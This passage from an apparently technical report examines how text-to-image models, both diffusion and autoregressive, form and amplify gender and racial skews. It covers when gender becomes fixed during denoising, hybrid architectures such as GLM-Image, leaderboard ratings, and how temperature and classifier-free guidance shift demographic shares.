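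### Switching the gender word partway

To find out when the differences form, the researchers decoded the model's prediction of the finished picture after each step. They also tested this more directly by using a prompt for one gender in the early steps and a prompt for the other in the rest. If gender were still undetermined at the switch, the finished picture would always match the second prompt.

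| Model | Steps until the layout gap reaches 80% of its final size | Steps until 90% of guesses show the requested gender | Steps before the switch | First prompt's layout kept | Images showing the second gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 12% | 26% | 40% | 81% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 11% | 21% | 36% | 77% | 81% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 11% | 11% | 21% | 81% | 50% |
| PixArt-Σ | 25% | 35% | 40% | 57% | 100% |

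The most striking result came from FLUX.1-dev, where half the images still showed the other gender even though the second prompt named a gender and guided 79% of the steps. With a neutral prompt, no later word counteracts the early steps, so an early lean towards a man may be even more likely to last, though the audit didn't test neutral prompts in this way.

PixArt-Σ is an exception. Its guesses usually showed the first gender before the switch, yet the final image showed the second prompt's gender every time. A gender visible in the guess can therefore still be reversed. The percentages are hard to compare across models because each sampler spaces its noise levels differently, and a quarter of PixArt-Σ's schedule is only five steps.

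*Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) points out a further problem with reading gender from an early guess. At high noise the guess is a blurry average, which makes image classifiers unreliable just when the model settles attributes such as gender. The model may therefore commit to a gender earlier than the third column of the table suggests.

Next-scale autoregressive models also settle the main content early, mostly in the first two of ten scales in the work of Jiang and colleagues. Both diffusion and autoregressive models can therefore work from coarse to fine, although raster-order autoregressive models do not.

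### When a path commits to one class

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, the physicists Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) studied the same question with simpler data. They trained diffusion models on pairs of image classes, such as pandas and seashores. They stopped generation partway, copied the unfinished image and completed the two copies with different noise. The two finished images belonged to the same class half the time if the copy was made early, as chance predicts for two equally common classes, and almost always if it was made late. They call this transition speciation, by analogy with evolution.

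Their theory predicts when it happens. If Λ is the variance of the data along its main direction of variation, the crossover comes when

$$\bar\alpha_t = \frac{1}{\Lambda}$$

in the notation used above. For 16-pixel-wide pictures of pandas and seashores, Λ is about 3, so the paths separate when the image's strength in the mixture reaches 57%. For 32-pixel versions, Λ is about 12 and the figure is 29%. The model with larger pictures therefore commits earlier in generation, since there is more evidence to average over. The copying experiments agreed well with these predictions.

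Images of a man and a woman in the same job differ far less than images of a panda and a seashore, so by this theory gender should become fixed after the overall scene. The POSE timings fit that order in three models, but in FLUX.1-dev the layout and the gender appeared together. Repeating the copying experiment with "a photo of a nurse" would show when gender becomes fixed under a neutral prompt.

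Commitment can be defined in more than one way. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes the moment when an individual path belongs to one class from the moment when the distribution of noisy images first develops separate peaks, and the two can come at different times. The first definition is the relevant one for asking why the nurse in a particular image came out as a woman.

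Autoregressive models, like diffusion models, can settle features of their output suddenly. *Critical windows* (2024) studies the narrow intervals in which this happens in diffusion models, and *Blink of an eye* (2025) covers both kinds of model with a single theory.

In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculated when a simplified diffusion model can first detect each class during generation. With a split such as 70% to 30%, both classes become detectable at about the same time, but a very rare class becomes detectable later. In data with 10,000 dimensions, a class that makes up 1% of the images would become detectable at an image strength of roughly 10%, compared with 1% for a common class. If so, a model might handle a 30% minority normally but have fewer steps in which to form a 1% minority. The calculation doesn't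 predict how often the rare class appears in the output.

### Where gender shows up in Stable Diffusion

*Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) distinguishes a skew in who appears when the prompt is neutral from the changes a gender word makes to the rest of the picture. POSE measures those changes.

The same three researchers examined both when they compared neutral, feminine and masculine versions of captions. Images from neutral captions were more similar to those from masculine captions than to those from feminine ones, and the text embeddings and latents followed the same pattern. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the average similarity, measured with the vision model DINO, was 0.581 between neutral and masculine images and 0.545 between neutral and feminine ones. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with every image measure they tried, in three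 versions of Stable Diffusion and five sets of prompts.

They summarise this as "person = man". A simpler reading is that neutral prompts produced men more often than women. If six in ten neutral images show a man, the average neutral image will be closer to the masculine version, even if no individual picture is unusual. The finding confirms a male default but doesn't show a second bias.

Wu and colleagues detected the objects in each image and used cross-attention maps to check whether any word in the prompt had guided them. Objects named in the prompt usually appeared at similar rates for men and women, but the rates for unnamed objects differed significantly in every set of prompts, even when no word had guided the objects. In one set, after adjustment for the number of prompts, 91% of the baseball teams appeared in images from masculine prompts, compared with 22% of the salads and 11%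 of the families. The denoising network probably added the unguided objects to fit the person it was already forming. Making the text embedding of "nurse" neutral would not stop the network from doing this.

### Comparing the training objectives

An autoregressive model's cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its training data. Minimizing the denoising loss also allows a diffusion model to reproduce that distribution. At each noise level, the loss is lowest when the model's estimate is the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. These averages determine the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. A sampler that follows the exact score in small enough steps generates images with the same distribution as the training data.

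| | Autoregressive model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | Cross-entropy on the next token | Squared error in the noise or velocity |
| Relation to likelihood | Exact likelihood of the tokens | Usually a reweighted lower bound |
| Best possible prediction | True probability of each token | Average over possible clean images |
| If 80% of the images show men | Generates 80% men | Generates 80% men |

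Both training objectives penalize mistakes about proportions. In the earlier example, an autoregressive model that exaggerated an 80% share to 95% raised its loss from 0.50 to 0.64. A diffusion model that exaggerates the share by the same amount makes slightly worse noise estimates. The extra error also comes to 0.14 when summed over all noise levels, using the weights of the likelihood bound and very small steps. The choice of objective alone therefore gives no reason to expect more stereotyping from one type of model than from the other.

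Real training departs from this ideal, partly because of how the loss weights each noise level. These weights wouldn't matter if the network could fit every noise level perfectly, but a limited network mainly reduces the errors with the largest weights. The unweighted loss emphasises high noise levels more than the variational bound does. An image's main features are determined at those levels, so the unweighted loss might reproduce the proportions in the training data more accurately. This is a guess from the equations, and testing it would require training with each loss on the same data, including flow matching, which weights the noise levels differently again.

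Limited capacity can also lead a model to produce realistic pictures in the wrong proportions. Biroli and colleagues warn that smoothing the score, which helps prevent a model from memorising its training images, could have this effect. A small error at high noise shifts the point at which paths divide between men and women, but the later steps still draw a convincing person either way. The shift could favour either the minority or the majority, and measures of image quality could easily miss it.

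Stopping training too early is more likely to favour the majority. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) describes how models trained by gradient descent first fit the majority and only later pick up the features of the minority, so an unfinished model, whether diffusion or autoregressive, can exaggerate an imbalance that further training would reduce. However, in Nicoletti and colleagues' analysis, the variety within a class mattered more than its size, and a diffusion model generally learned the more varied class first. If the women in pictures of a job varied more in dress than the men, the model might learn to depict them first even though they were the minority.

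Even a well-trained model can produce a skew that is not in its training data, because the sampler follows the learned estimates only approximately. Roos and colleagues both amplified and reduced bias in the output of trained diffusion models by changing only the sampling settings.

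## Image quality, speed and the rise of hybrid models

Users want good-looking pictures that match the prompt and arrive quickly. Diffusion models led in most of these respects from 2022 to 2024. Autoregressive models then caught up, and many current systems combine the two.

### Scores for quality and prompt-following

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a large batch of generated pictures with a batch of real ones. A program runs both through Inception, an image classifier, and compares the mean μ and the spread σ of the features that the classifier extracts. For a single feature the formula is

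$$\text{FID} = (\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{real}} - \sigma_{\text{gen}})^2$$

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) covers 2,048 image features and the correlations between them, and a lower score is better. Text-to-image researchers usually generate pictures for 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and call the test zero-shot if the model never trained on COCO.

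FID ignores captions, so swapping the pictures between captions would not change the score. For the same reason, it can fail to detect stereotypes. A model that makes every doctor a man and every nurse a woman could score as well as one that shows men and women in both jobs. FID can also differ from human preferences. Podell and colleagues found that human raters preferred SDXL's pictures to those from earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, even though SDXL had a worse FID.

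Preference rankings ask people directly. Sites such as Arena and Artificial Analysis show a visitor two pictures from unnamed models and ask which is better. They convert the votes into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results, cautions that the votes reflect taste rather than absolute ability, and that gaps within the margin of error are ties. Voters also see only one picture from each model at a time, so a model that always draws male CEOs loses nothing.

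Ratings from different dates aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis rated GPT Image 2 at 1339 points in June 2026, but its *Text to Image Leaderboard* listed the model at 1171 in September.

Good models are also harder to rank than bad ones. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test in which Everypixel, a company that sells image generation, had 13 production professionals judge leading models. Their preferences depended on the task. GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall, but had no statistically clear advantage over them in direct comparisons.

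Prompt-following tests are more objective but narrower. GenEval tests models on simple scenes with a given number, colour or position of objects, and uses an object detector to check the results. A perfect score is 1. A model can pass and still produce ugly pictures. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its autoregressive Janus-Pro scored 0.80 on GenEval and DALL-E 3 scored 0.67. Yet votes on Artificial Analysis gave Janus-Pro a rating of 532 and DALL-E 3 a rating of 776, which means DALL-E 3 would win about 80% of direct comparisons. HKU Business School's *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released* also reported poor results for Janus-Pro.

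### From DALL-E to a tie in 2022

The developers' own papers give the following zero-shot COCO scores, except that DALL-E's is the approximate figure in Yu and colleagues' comparison:

| Date | Model | Kind | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | DALL-E | Autoregressive | About 28 |
| December 2021 | Latent diffusion | Diffusion | 12.63 |
| March 2022 | Make-A-Scene (Meta) | Autoregressive | 11.84 |
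| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Diffusion | 10.39 |
| May 2022 | Imagen (Google) | Diffusion | 7.27 |
| June 2022 | Parti (Google) | Autoregressive | 7.23 |

Rombach and colleagues' latent diffusion model had 1.45 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as DALL-E, and its FID was less than half of DALL-E's. Much of the improvement in FID came from classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that makes the image match the prompt more closely. Without guidance, the model's FID was 23.31.

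Google then reached almost exactly the same score, a month apart, with a diffusion model, Imagen, and an autoregressive model, Parti. The comparison is not quite even, because Parti had 20 billion parameters and Yu and colleagues picked each of its pictures from 16 candidates. Imagen's main denoising network had 2 billion parameters, plus a separate text encoder. Still, Parti's score is evidence against the idea that predicting tokens severely limits image quality.

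DALL-E 2 provided a closer comparison. A "prior" first turns the caption into a CLIP image embedding, a vector that summarises the picture to be made, and a diffusion decoder then renders the picture. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues tested an autoregressive prior and a diffusion prior with this decoder, and got FIDs of 10.63 and 10.39 respectively. They chose the diffusion prior, which also needed less computation. The rejected version, which combined an autoregressive prior with a diffusion decoder, was a hybrid of the kind that became common four years later.

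### Diffusion's lead and the return of autoregression

Diffusion became the dominant approach after 2022, partly for reasons unrelated to image quality. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion and build on it, while Google kept Parti private. SDXL, DALL-E 3, Imagen 3 and FLUX.1 all used diffusion.

Autoregressive models first became competitive again on ImageNet, where the model receives a class label instead of a text prompt. In 2024 Tian and colleagues' VAR reached an FID of 1.73, compared with 2.27 for DiT, a diffusion transformer. Two months later, in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues reported an FID of 2.18 for LlamaGen, which predicts image tokens in ordinary raster order.

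In October 2024, Marioriyad, Rezaei and colleagues replied with *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive*. They compared the text-to-image version of LlamaGen with FLUX, DALL-E 3 and older diffusion models on T2I-CompBench, whose prompts combine several objects with particular colours, shapes, textures and positions. When the researchers accounted for model size and generation time, LlamaGen fell short of the best diffusion models. FLUX did about as well as DALL-E 3. In DeepSeek's tables, LlamaGen also trails SDXL on GenEval, scoring 0.32 to SDXL's 0.55.

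That result came from one autoregressive model with 775 million parameters, and it was soon out of date. Janus-Pro passed DALL-E 3 on GenEval three months later, though voters disliked its pictures. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with image generation built into GPT-4o, which did well on both kinds of test. Yan, Ye and colleagues measured GPT-4o's GenEval score at 0.84 in *GPT-ImgEval* (2025). OpenAI sells a version to developers as GPT Image 1. It has 1010 points on the September 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis and Imagen 3 has 915, so voters would prefer the OpenAI model 63% of the time.

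Diffusion caught up within six months. ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, which its developers describe as a diffusion transformer, appeared in September 2025 and has 1028 points. The claim in the title *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* was therefore wrong as a general rule by the spring of 2025, and by the autumn neither type of model was generally better.

### The rankings in late 2026

OpenAI leads both main rankings. Its GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst is first on Artificial Analysis with 1195 points, ahead of the highest-ranked models from SpaceXAI (1153), Microsoft (1148) and Google (1124). The highest-ranked model with open weights, which anyone can download, is Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 with 1035. Voters would choose the OpenAI model over Qwen-Image-2.1 about 72% of the time.

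In newer results from Arena (2026), dated 29 November, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst has 1422 points in the art category and its successor, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, has 1418, effectively a tie. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 follows with 1376, and Qwen-Image-2.1 is again the best open model. IT之家 reports that Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's overall image ranking in 11th place that week, the highest position for a Chinese model.

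We can learn little from these positions about which kind of generator is better, because the leading developers often don't disclose which kind they use. The next table includes several leading models and some lower-ranked ones for comparison. It marks cases where the only official statement is about an earlier version.

| Model and developer | Rating on Artificial Analysis | Weights | What the developer has stated |
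|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, OpenAI | 1195 | Closed | Declined to answer for Images 2.0, the previous version |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0, SpaceXAI | 1153 | Closed | Autoregressive, for Aurora, a 2024 predecessor |
| Nano Banana Pro, Google | 1100 | Closed | Not disclosed |
| Qwen-Image-2.1, Alibaba | 1035 | Open | Diffusion, for the first Qwen-Image |
| Seedream 4.0, ByteDance | 1028 | Closed | Diffusion |
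| FLUX.2 [dev], Black Forest Labs | 1000 | Open | Diffusion, trained by flow matching |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct, Tencent | 994 | Open | Hybrid |
| GLM-Image, Zhipu AI | 889 | Open | Hybrid |
| Infinity 8B, ByteDance | 874 | Open | Autoregressive, next-scale |
| Janus-Pro, DeepSeek | 532 | Open | Autoregressive, next-token |

Among open models, the diffusion models at the top are rated well above the purely autoregressive ones at the bottom, but they are also newer. Infinity, an autoregressive model from early 2025, is rated above two leading open diffusion models from the months before it, FLUX.1 [dev] (841) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (839). Size and tuning also matter a great deal. The largest and smallest FLUX.2 models are 160 points apart, the same gap as between OpenAI's leading model and the best open one.

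### What OpenAI has disclosed, and what outsiders infer

In its March 2025 addendum to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI contrasted DALL-E, a diffusion model, with 4o image generation, which it called "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". But the launch post included a generated picture of a whiteboard with text describing tokens that go through a transformer and then through diffusion to become pixels. If that text described the real system, GPT-4o was a hybrid, but OpenAI didn't confirm this.

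Yan and colleagues tested the idea without access to GPT-4o's internals. They trained a classifier to distinguish pictures made by a diffusion decoder from those made by the kind of decoder used in VAR, and it classified GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion-made. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o uses a diffusion decoder, but the classifier had only two options, so it couldn't have identified a third design.

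OpenAI disclosed less about Images 2.0, which was released in April 2026 and sold to developers as GPT Image 2. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*, the company called it a "generalist model" and declined to say whether it used diffusion, autoregression or both. Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports that the research lead, Boyuan Chen, confirmed that the architecture was "revamped from scratch", so the 2025 statement about GPT-4o may not apply to the new model.

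Trilogy AI's *How the Machines Finally Learned to Draw* describes models of this type as predicting image tokens and then rendering them with a small diffusion decoder. This description is an outsider's guess, and Transfusion is the wrong name for the design it describes. Transfusion is a 2024 Meta method in which a single transformer predicts text tokens and denoises image patches, without passing a finished set of image tokens to a separate decoder.

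OpenAI charges $30 per million tokens of image output, so an image that costs 4 cents corresponds to roughly 1,300 tokens. This pricing doesn't show that the model predicted those tokens one by one, because a company can bill by the token however it makes the picture.

Uncertainty about model type affects a large share of all generated images. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Images and the related developer models produce more than 3 billion images a week. An audit can measure the stereotypes in those images, but nobody outside the company can reliably tell whether an autoregressive or a diffusion model produced them.

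Open models are easier to classify. Alibaba released the first Qwen-Image with a detailed technical report, and Willison (2025) describes the model in *Qwen-Image* as a diffusion transformer with 20 billion parameters.

### How GLM-Image plans and then renders

GLM-Image, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in January 2026, makes the division of labour in a hybrid easy to follow. It has 16 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens"* explains that 9 billion belong to an autoregressive module based on the language model GLM-4, and 7 billion to a diffusion decoder. *Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation via Distillation with Local Response Regularization* (2026) sets out how they connect. Suppose the prompt is "a nurse beside a door with a sign reading 'Ward 6'":

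1. The autoregressive module reads the prompt and predicts a grid of image tokens one after another. These are semantic tokens, which represent content and layout (a person here, a door there) and leave out most of the fine detail.
2. Software enlarges the grid to match the finer grid on which the diffusion decoder works.
3. A separate glyph encoder takes the words that should appear in the picture, "Ward 6", and encodes their characters.
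4. The diffusion decoder starts from random noise. At each step it estimates the velocity, the direction between image and noise, from the noisy latent, the encoded characters, the image tokens and the time.
5. Software moves the latent a little along that direction and returns to step 4. After the last step, the latent becomes a picture between 1,024 and 2,048 pixels wide.

Step 4 can be written as

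$$v = F_\theta(x_t,\; h_{\text{glyph}},\; p_{\text{AR}},\; t)$$

where x_t is the noisy latent, h_glyph the encoded characters, p_AR the image tokens and t the time. The autoregressive module finishes before the denoising begins, and its tokens stay the same at every step.

The decoder's four inputs do not include the prompt. It receives the characters for "Ward 6", but the word "nurse" can reach it only through the image tokens. If the tokens specify a woman, a stereotype attached to that word came from the autoregressive module. If they specify only a person in scrubs, the decoder has to fill in details such as apparent gender, and it may have learned from its own training images that people in scrubs are usually women. A researcher could separate the two cases by rendering one set of tokens from 100 different noise samples and counting how often the apparent gender changes.

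GLM-Image also shows that a sensible division of labour doesn't guarantee popular pictures. It scored 889 points, about the same as the 888 for the first Qwen-Image, a diffusion model released five months earlier. Zhipu designed GLM-Image mainly for pictures with a lot of text and factual content, which voters in a general comparison may undervalue.

### Why the plan can leave out detail

A purely autoregressive model has to encode all of an image's detail in its tokens, because the tokeniser's decoder can only reconstruct what they contain. In a hybrid model, a diffusion decoder can generate plausible skin, fabric and foliage that the tokens don't fully specify, so the tokens can mainly encode meaning.

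*Know, then Draw* (2026) tested this with tokenisers that preserve different kinds of information. The researchers first trained a generator to predict image tokens, then trained it further to render pictures by diffusion. They kept the other settings fixed. On GenEval, here scored out of 100, the order of the first two tokenisers reversed:

| Tokeniser | Autoregression only | After diffusion training |
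|---|---|---|
| Built to reconstruct images | 57.49 | 54.67 |
| Semantic, with a decoder | 50.44 | 65.51 |

A third tokeniser kept only meaning and had no image decoder, so the generator couldn't turn its tokens into pictures after the first stage. Learning to predict those tokens still prepared the generator well for the second stage. The tokens that make the best pictures by themselves can therefore be the wrong choice for a hybrid.

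This affects where bias could enter. Semantic tokens are likely to preserve the difference between a nurse and a mechanic, but may not preserve skin tone or apparent age. The diffusion part has to fill in whatever the tokens omit, using what it learned in its own training.

### One system, two answers

*Kelix Technical Report* (2026) describes another hybrid, in which a language model plans the picture autoregressively and passes its hidden states, the vectors from its last layer, directly to a diffusion transformer. These vectors don't go through a codebook, so they can carry finer distinctions than GLM-Image's token numbers. The diffusion transformer then denoises a latent in the same way as GLM-Image's decoder.

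Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 combines autoregression and diffusion in one network. Although its 2025 technical report describes the framework as autoregressive, the model predicts only text token by token and generates image tokens by denoising.

| System | Autoregressive part | Diffusion part |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E (2021) | All image tokens | None |
| MAR | The sequence of patches | The contents of each patch |
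| GLM-Image | Semantic tokens for the whole picture | The latent, with all fine detail |
| Kelix | Hidden states for the whole picture | The latent, with all fine detail |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Text, including any written reasoning | The whole picture |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | None | The whole picture |

Of the four hybrid systems, MAR alternates between autoregression and diffusion for every patch, so it has no finished plan that a researcher could inspect, whereas GLM-Image does. HunyuanImage makes every pixel by diffusion, but its written reasoning can determine a nurse's gender before the drawing starts, as can Janus-Pro's.

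A comparison of autoregressive and diffusion systems may compare the parts that plan the image, the parts that render it, or both. To find out whether the method matters, researchers would have to change one part and keep the other the same. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues did this in 2022 when they compared autoregressive and diffusion priors for DALL-E 2, but they measured image quality and did not count which groups of people appeared in the images.

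### Speed

Diffusion models were once the obvious choice for speed because they need far fewer steps than next-token models, but developers have since reduced the number of steps for both.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2024) timed Infinity, their next-scale model with 2 billion parameters, against Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a diffusion model of the same size. Infinity made a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in 0.8 seconds, 2.6 times as fast as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Speeds vary far more among autoregressive models. Before the FlashAR conversion, Emu3.5-Image needed well over a minute to make a much smaller picture.

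Diffusion developers speed up generation by distillation, in which a model learns to do in a few steps what the original does in many. Quality need not fall much. On Artificial Analysis, FLUX.2 [dev] has 1000 points and costs $12 per thousand pictures. Turbo, a faster version from the company Fal, has 998 points and costs $8, and an even cheaper one, Flash, has 984 and costs $5. SDXL Lightning, a fast version of SDXL, is rated higher than the original (719 against 677).

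Either the autoregressive part or the diffusion part of a hybrid model can be slow. *Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation* reduces GLM-Image's denoising to four steps and leaves its autoregressive module unchanged, while FlashAR speeds up token prediction. A developer could presumably use both.

OpenAI's products have also become faster. At launch, GPT-4o often took up to a minute per picture. Images 2.5 cut the waiting time by up to half compared with Images 2.0, and gen-ai.news' *OpenAI Launches GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst* (2026) reports that the Flare version, released in November, can return a picture in as little as six seconds. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the architecture, so it's impossible to tell how much of the speedup came from a different method and how much from smaller models or better hardware.

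### Cost

Outsiders can check how much memory an open model needs. vLLM's *GLM Image*, a guide to running the model, recommends a single Nvidia H100-class GPU, with about 33 GB for the weights, roughly what 16 billion parameters should need at two bytes each. A hybrid has to store both a planner and a renderer, even though they run one after the other.

Prices are a poor guide to the cost of each method, because they include the seller's margin and depend on the settings. Artificial Analysis lists GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at 21 cents per picture on its maximum setting, while the median on Arena is 4 cents. Prices also don't consistently follow architecture. GLM-Image and the first Qwen-Image have almost the same rating, but GLM-Image costs $50 per thousand pictures and Qwen-Image costs $20. Infinity, rated only slightly lower, costs $1.70.

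## How sampling settings strengthen or weaken a skew

The sampler turns a trained network's probabilities or noise estimates into pictures. The user or developer chooses its settings, and changing them can shift the demographic mix of the people shown without retraining the network.

Suppose a model draws men 80% of the time for some job when the sampler follows the learned probabilities exactly. Each sampling setting changes that percentage differently.

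### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Three settings can reshape an autoregressive model's token probabilities before each draw. Temperature, T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_T(k) = \frac{p(k)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower one favours the likelier options. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that temperature never changes the order of the options. If gender were a single choice, with a probability of 0.8 for a man and 0.2 for a woman, a temperature of 0.5 would square these to 0.64 and 0.04, and the share of men would rise from 80% to 0.64/0.68 = 94%.

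Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely options. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced for text, keeps the smallest set of options whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both settings can change the skew abruptly. In the example, every picture shows a man with a top-k of 1 or a top-p of 0.8 or less. With a top-p of 0.9, both options remain and the share of men stays at 80%.

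Image developers use these settings cautiously because they reduce variety. *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (2024) tested them on LlamaGen. Raising k steadily improved FID, which is better when images are more varied, but lowered the Inception score, which depends mainly on how confidently a classifier recognises the pictures. Temperature and top-p had a similar trade-off, and the developers chose to sample from the whole codebook by default. *Improving Autoregressive Image Generation through Coarse-to-Fine Token Prediction* (2025) reports that both scores became much worse when the second stage of its model always took the most likely token. According to *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025), autoregressive image models rarely use top-p or temperature, though Infinity uses both.

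Lowering the temperature works badly for diffusion models. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) reports tests of two methods, one that shrinks the fresh noise at each step and one that scales up the noise estimate. Neither improved the scores much, and even a temperature of 0.98 made the pictures blurry.

### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance works for both kinds of model. During training, software removes the prompt from a random share of the examples, so the network learns to generate with and without one. During sampling, the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler moves from the prediction without the prompt towards the one with it, and then beyond. For a diffusion model the formula is

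$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + \gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

where ∅ is the empty prompt and γ is the guidance scale. A scale of 1 means no guidance. An autoregressive model applies the same formula to its logits ℓ, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities:

$$\hat\ell = \ell(z_{<i}, \varnothing) + \gamma\left[\ell(z_{<i}, c) - \ell(z_{<i}, \varnothing)\right]$$

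Few developers would give up guidance, because it improves FID (lower is better). The diffusion transformer DiT reached an ImageNet FID of 2.27 with a guidance scale of 1.5, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports 9.62 for it without guidance. LlamaGen had its best FID at a scale of 2.

*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes the effect as a tilt of the learned distribution:

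$$p_\gamma(x\mid c) \propto \frac{p(x\mid c)^{\gamma}}{p(x)^{\gamma-1}}$$

At a scale of 3, a picture's probability is therefore proportional to p(x|c) cubed over p(x) squared. The denominator strongly affects bias because it represents the model's default, which is what it draws without a prompt. If the default is half men, the weights in the example are 0.8³/0.5² = 2.048 for men and 0.2³/0.5² = 0.032 for women, so 98.5% of the pictures show men.

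The calculation is simpler with odds. If O_c is the odds of a man with the prompt and O_∅ the odds without it, the guided odds are

$$O_\gamma = O_\varnothing\left(\frac{O_c}{O_\varnothing}\right)^{\gamma}$$

| Men with the prompt, no guidance | Men without a prompt | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 94% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 80% | 36% | 17% | 3% |

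Guidance exaggerates how a prompt differs from the default, in either direction. In the second row, the share of men is the same for the job as for the default, so guidance doesn't change it. In the third, men are a smaller majority for the job than for the default, and guidance turns them into a small minority. A lower temperature would instead raise their share from 60% to 69%.

### The default share in real models

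Auditors can test the toy formula by plotting each job's share of women at a low scale against its share at a high scale. If the formula is right, jobs above the default should become more female at the high scale and jobs below it more male. The default should be the point where the two shares are equal.

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents this plot for 25 occupations and four prompt wordings. The crossover was at 61% women in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in a 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2. Both models therefore seem to draw more women than men by default, and guidance pushes a job drawn as 55% women towards men.

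This explains why guidance had a lopsided effect in FLUX.2. It moved the images further towards men in 96% of the combinations of job and wording for jobs held mostly by men in the United States, but further towards women in only 40% of those for jobs held mostly by women. The figures for Stable Diffusion 3 were much closer, at 75% and 71%.

To test the cause, Kim and colleagues shifted the embedding of the empty prompt towards "male" and left the job prompts unchanged. The crossing points moved to 52% and 50%, and the asymmetry shrank. This is good evidence that the default share matters, because nothing else had changed. Kim and colleagues suggest that the female default may be a by-product of developers rebalancing the training data or objective, though nobody outside the companies can check this. If they are right, an attempt at fairness would have made many guided pictures more male.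 In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the crossing point was on the male side of 50%, and the pattern was noisier.

One test had FLUX.2 generate images for 33 occupations at guidance scales from 1 to 5. For each occupation, the highest and lowest shares of women across those scales differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points. An audit that runs models at different settings, as *DALL-EVAL* did, therefore partly measures the effect of those settings.

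Kim and colleagues also trained a model on coloured digits so that they could compare its output directly with the training data. The digits stood for jobs and the colours for genders, with red making up between 20% and 80% of each digit's images. Without guidance, the colour shares in the output differed from those in the training data by about 2 percentage points, and the gap widened as the guidance scale rose. So in this experiment guidance caused most of the bias amplification, and the trained network caused very little. About two thirds of the widening occurred between the two lowest scales, as expected from the table above, where an 80% share has little room left to grow after a scale of 2.

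Race follows less regular patterns because one group's share can grow at the expense of several others. As guidance increased in Stable Diffusion 3, the largest racial group's share rose in pictures of authors but fell in pictures of singers and scientists.

### Why samplers only approximate the formulas

The toy calculation treats gender as one choice, but an autoregressive sampler applies temperature to each token separately. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls this "myopic" because the result differs from applying temperature to the complete sequence.

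The same temperature can strengthen or weaken a skew, depending on what the early tokens represent and how varied each group is. Suppose the men in pictures of a job wear eight different outfits, each in 10% of the pictures, and the women all wear one uniform, in the other 20%. If the first token determines the person's gender, a temperature of 0.5 gives 94% men, as before. But if the first token determines the clothes, squaring the probabilities gives 0.01 for each of the men's outfits and 0.04 for the uniform, so the share of men drops to 0.08/0.12 = 67%. At a temperature near zero, every picture would then show a woman. Mattei and Loureiro similarly dispute the common belief that a higher temperature always makes a language model's output more diverse.

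Guidance has a different problem in diffusion models, because the sampler tilts the distributions of noisy images. This does not give the same result as adding noise to the tilted distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, worked out an example in which each picture is a single number, with a variance of 2 without a prompt and 1 with it. At a guidance scale of 3, the tilt formula predicts a variance of 0.50. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step (DDPM) produces 0.39, and one that adds none (DDIM) produces 0.25. Both samplers lose more variety than the formula predicts, and by different amounts, although they would produce the same distribution without guidance.

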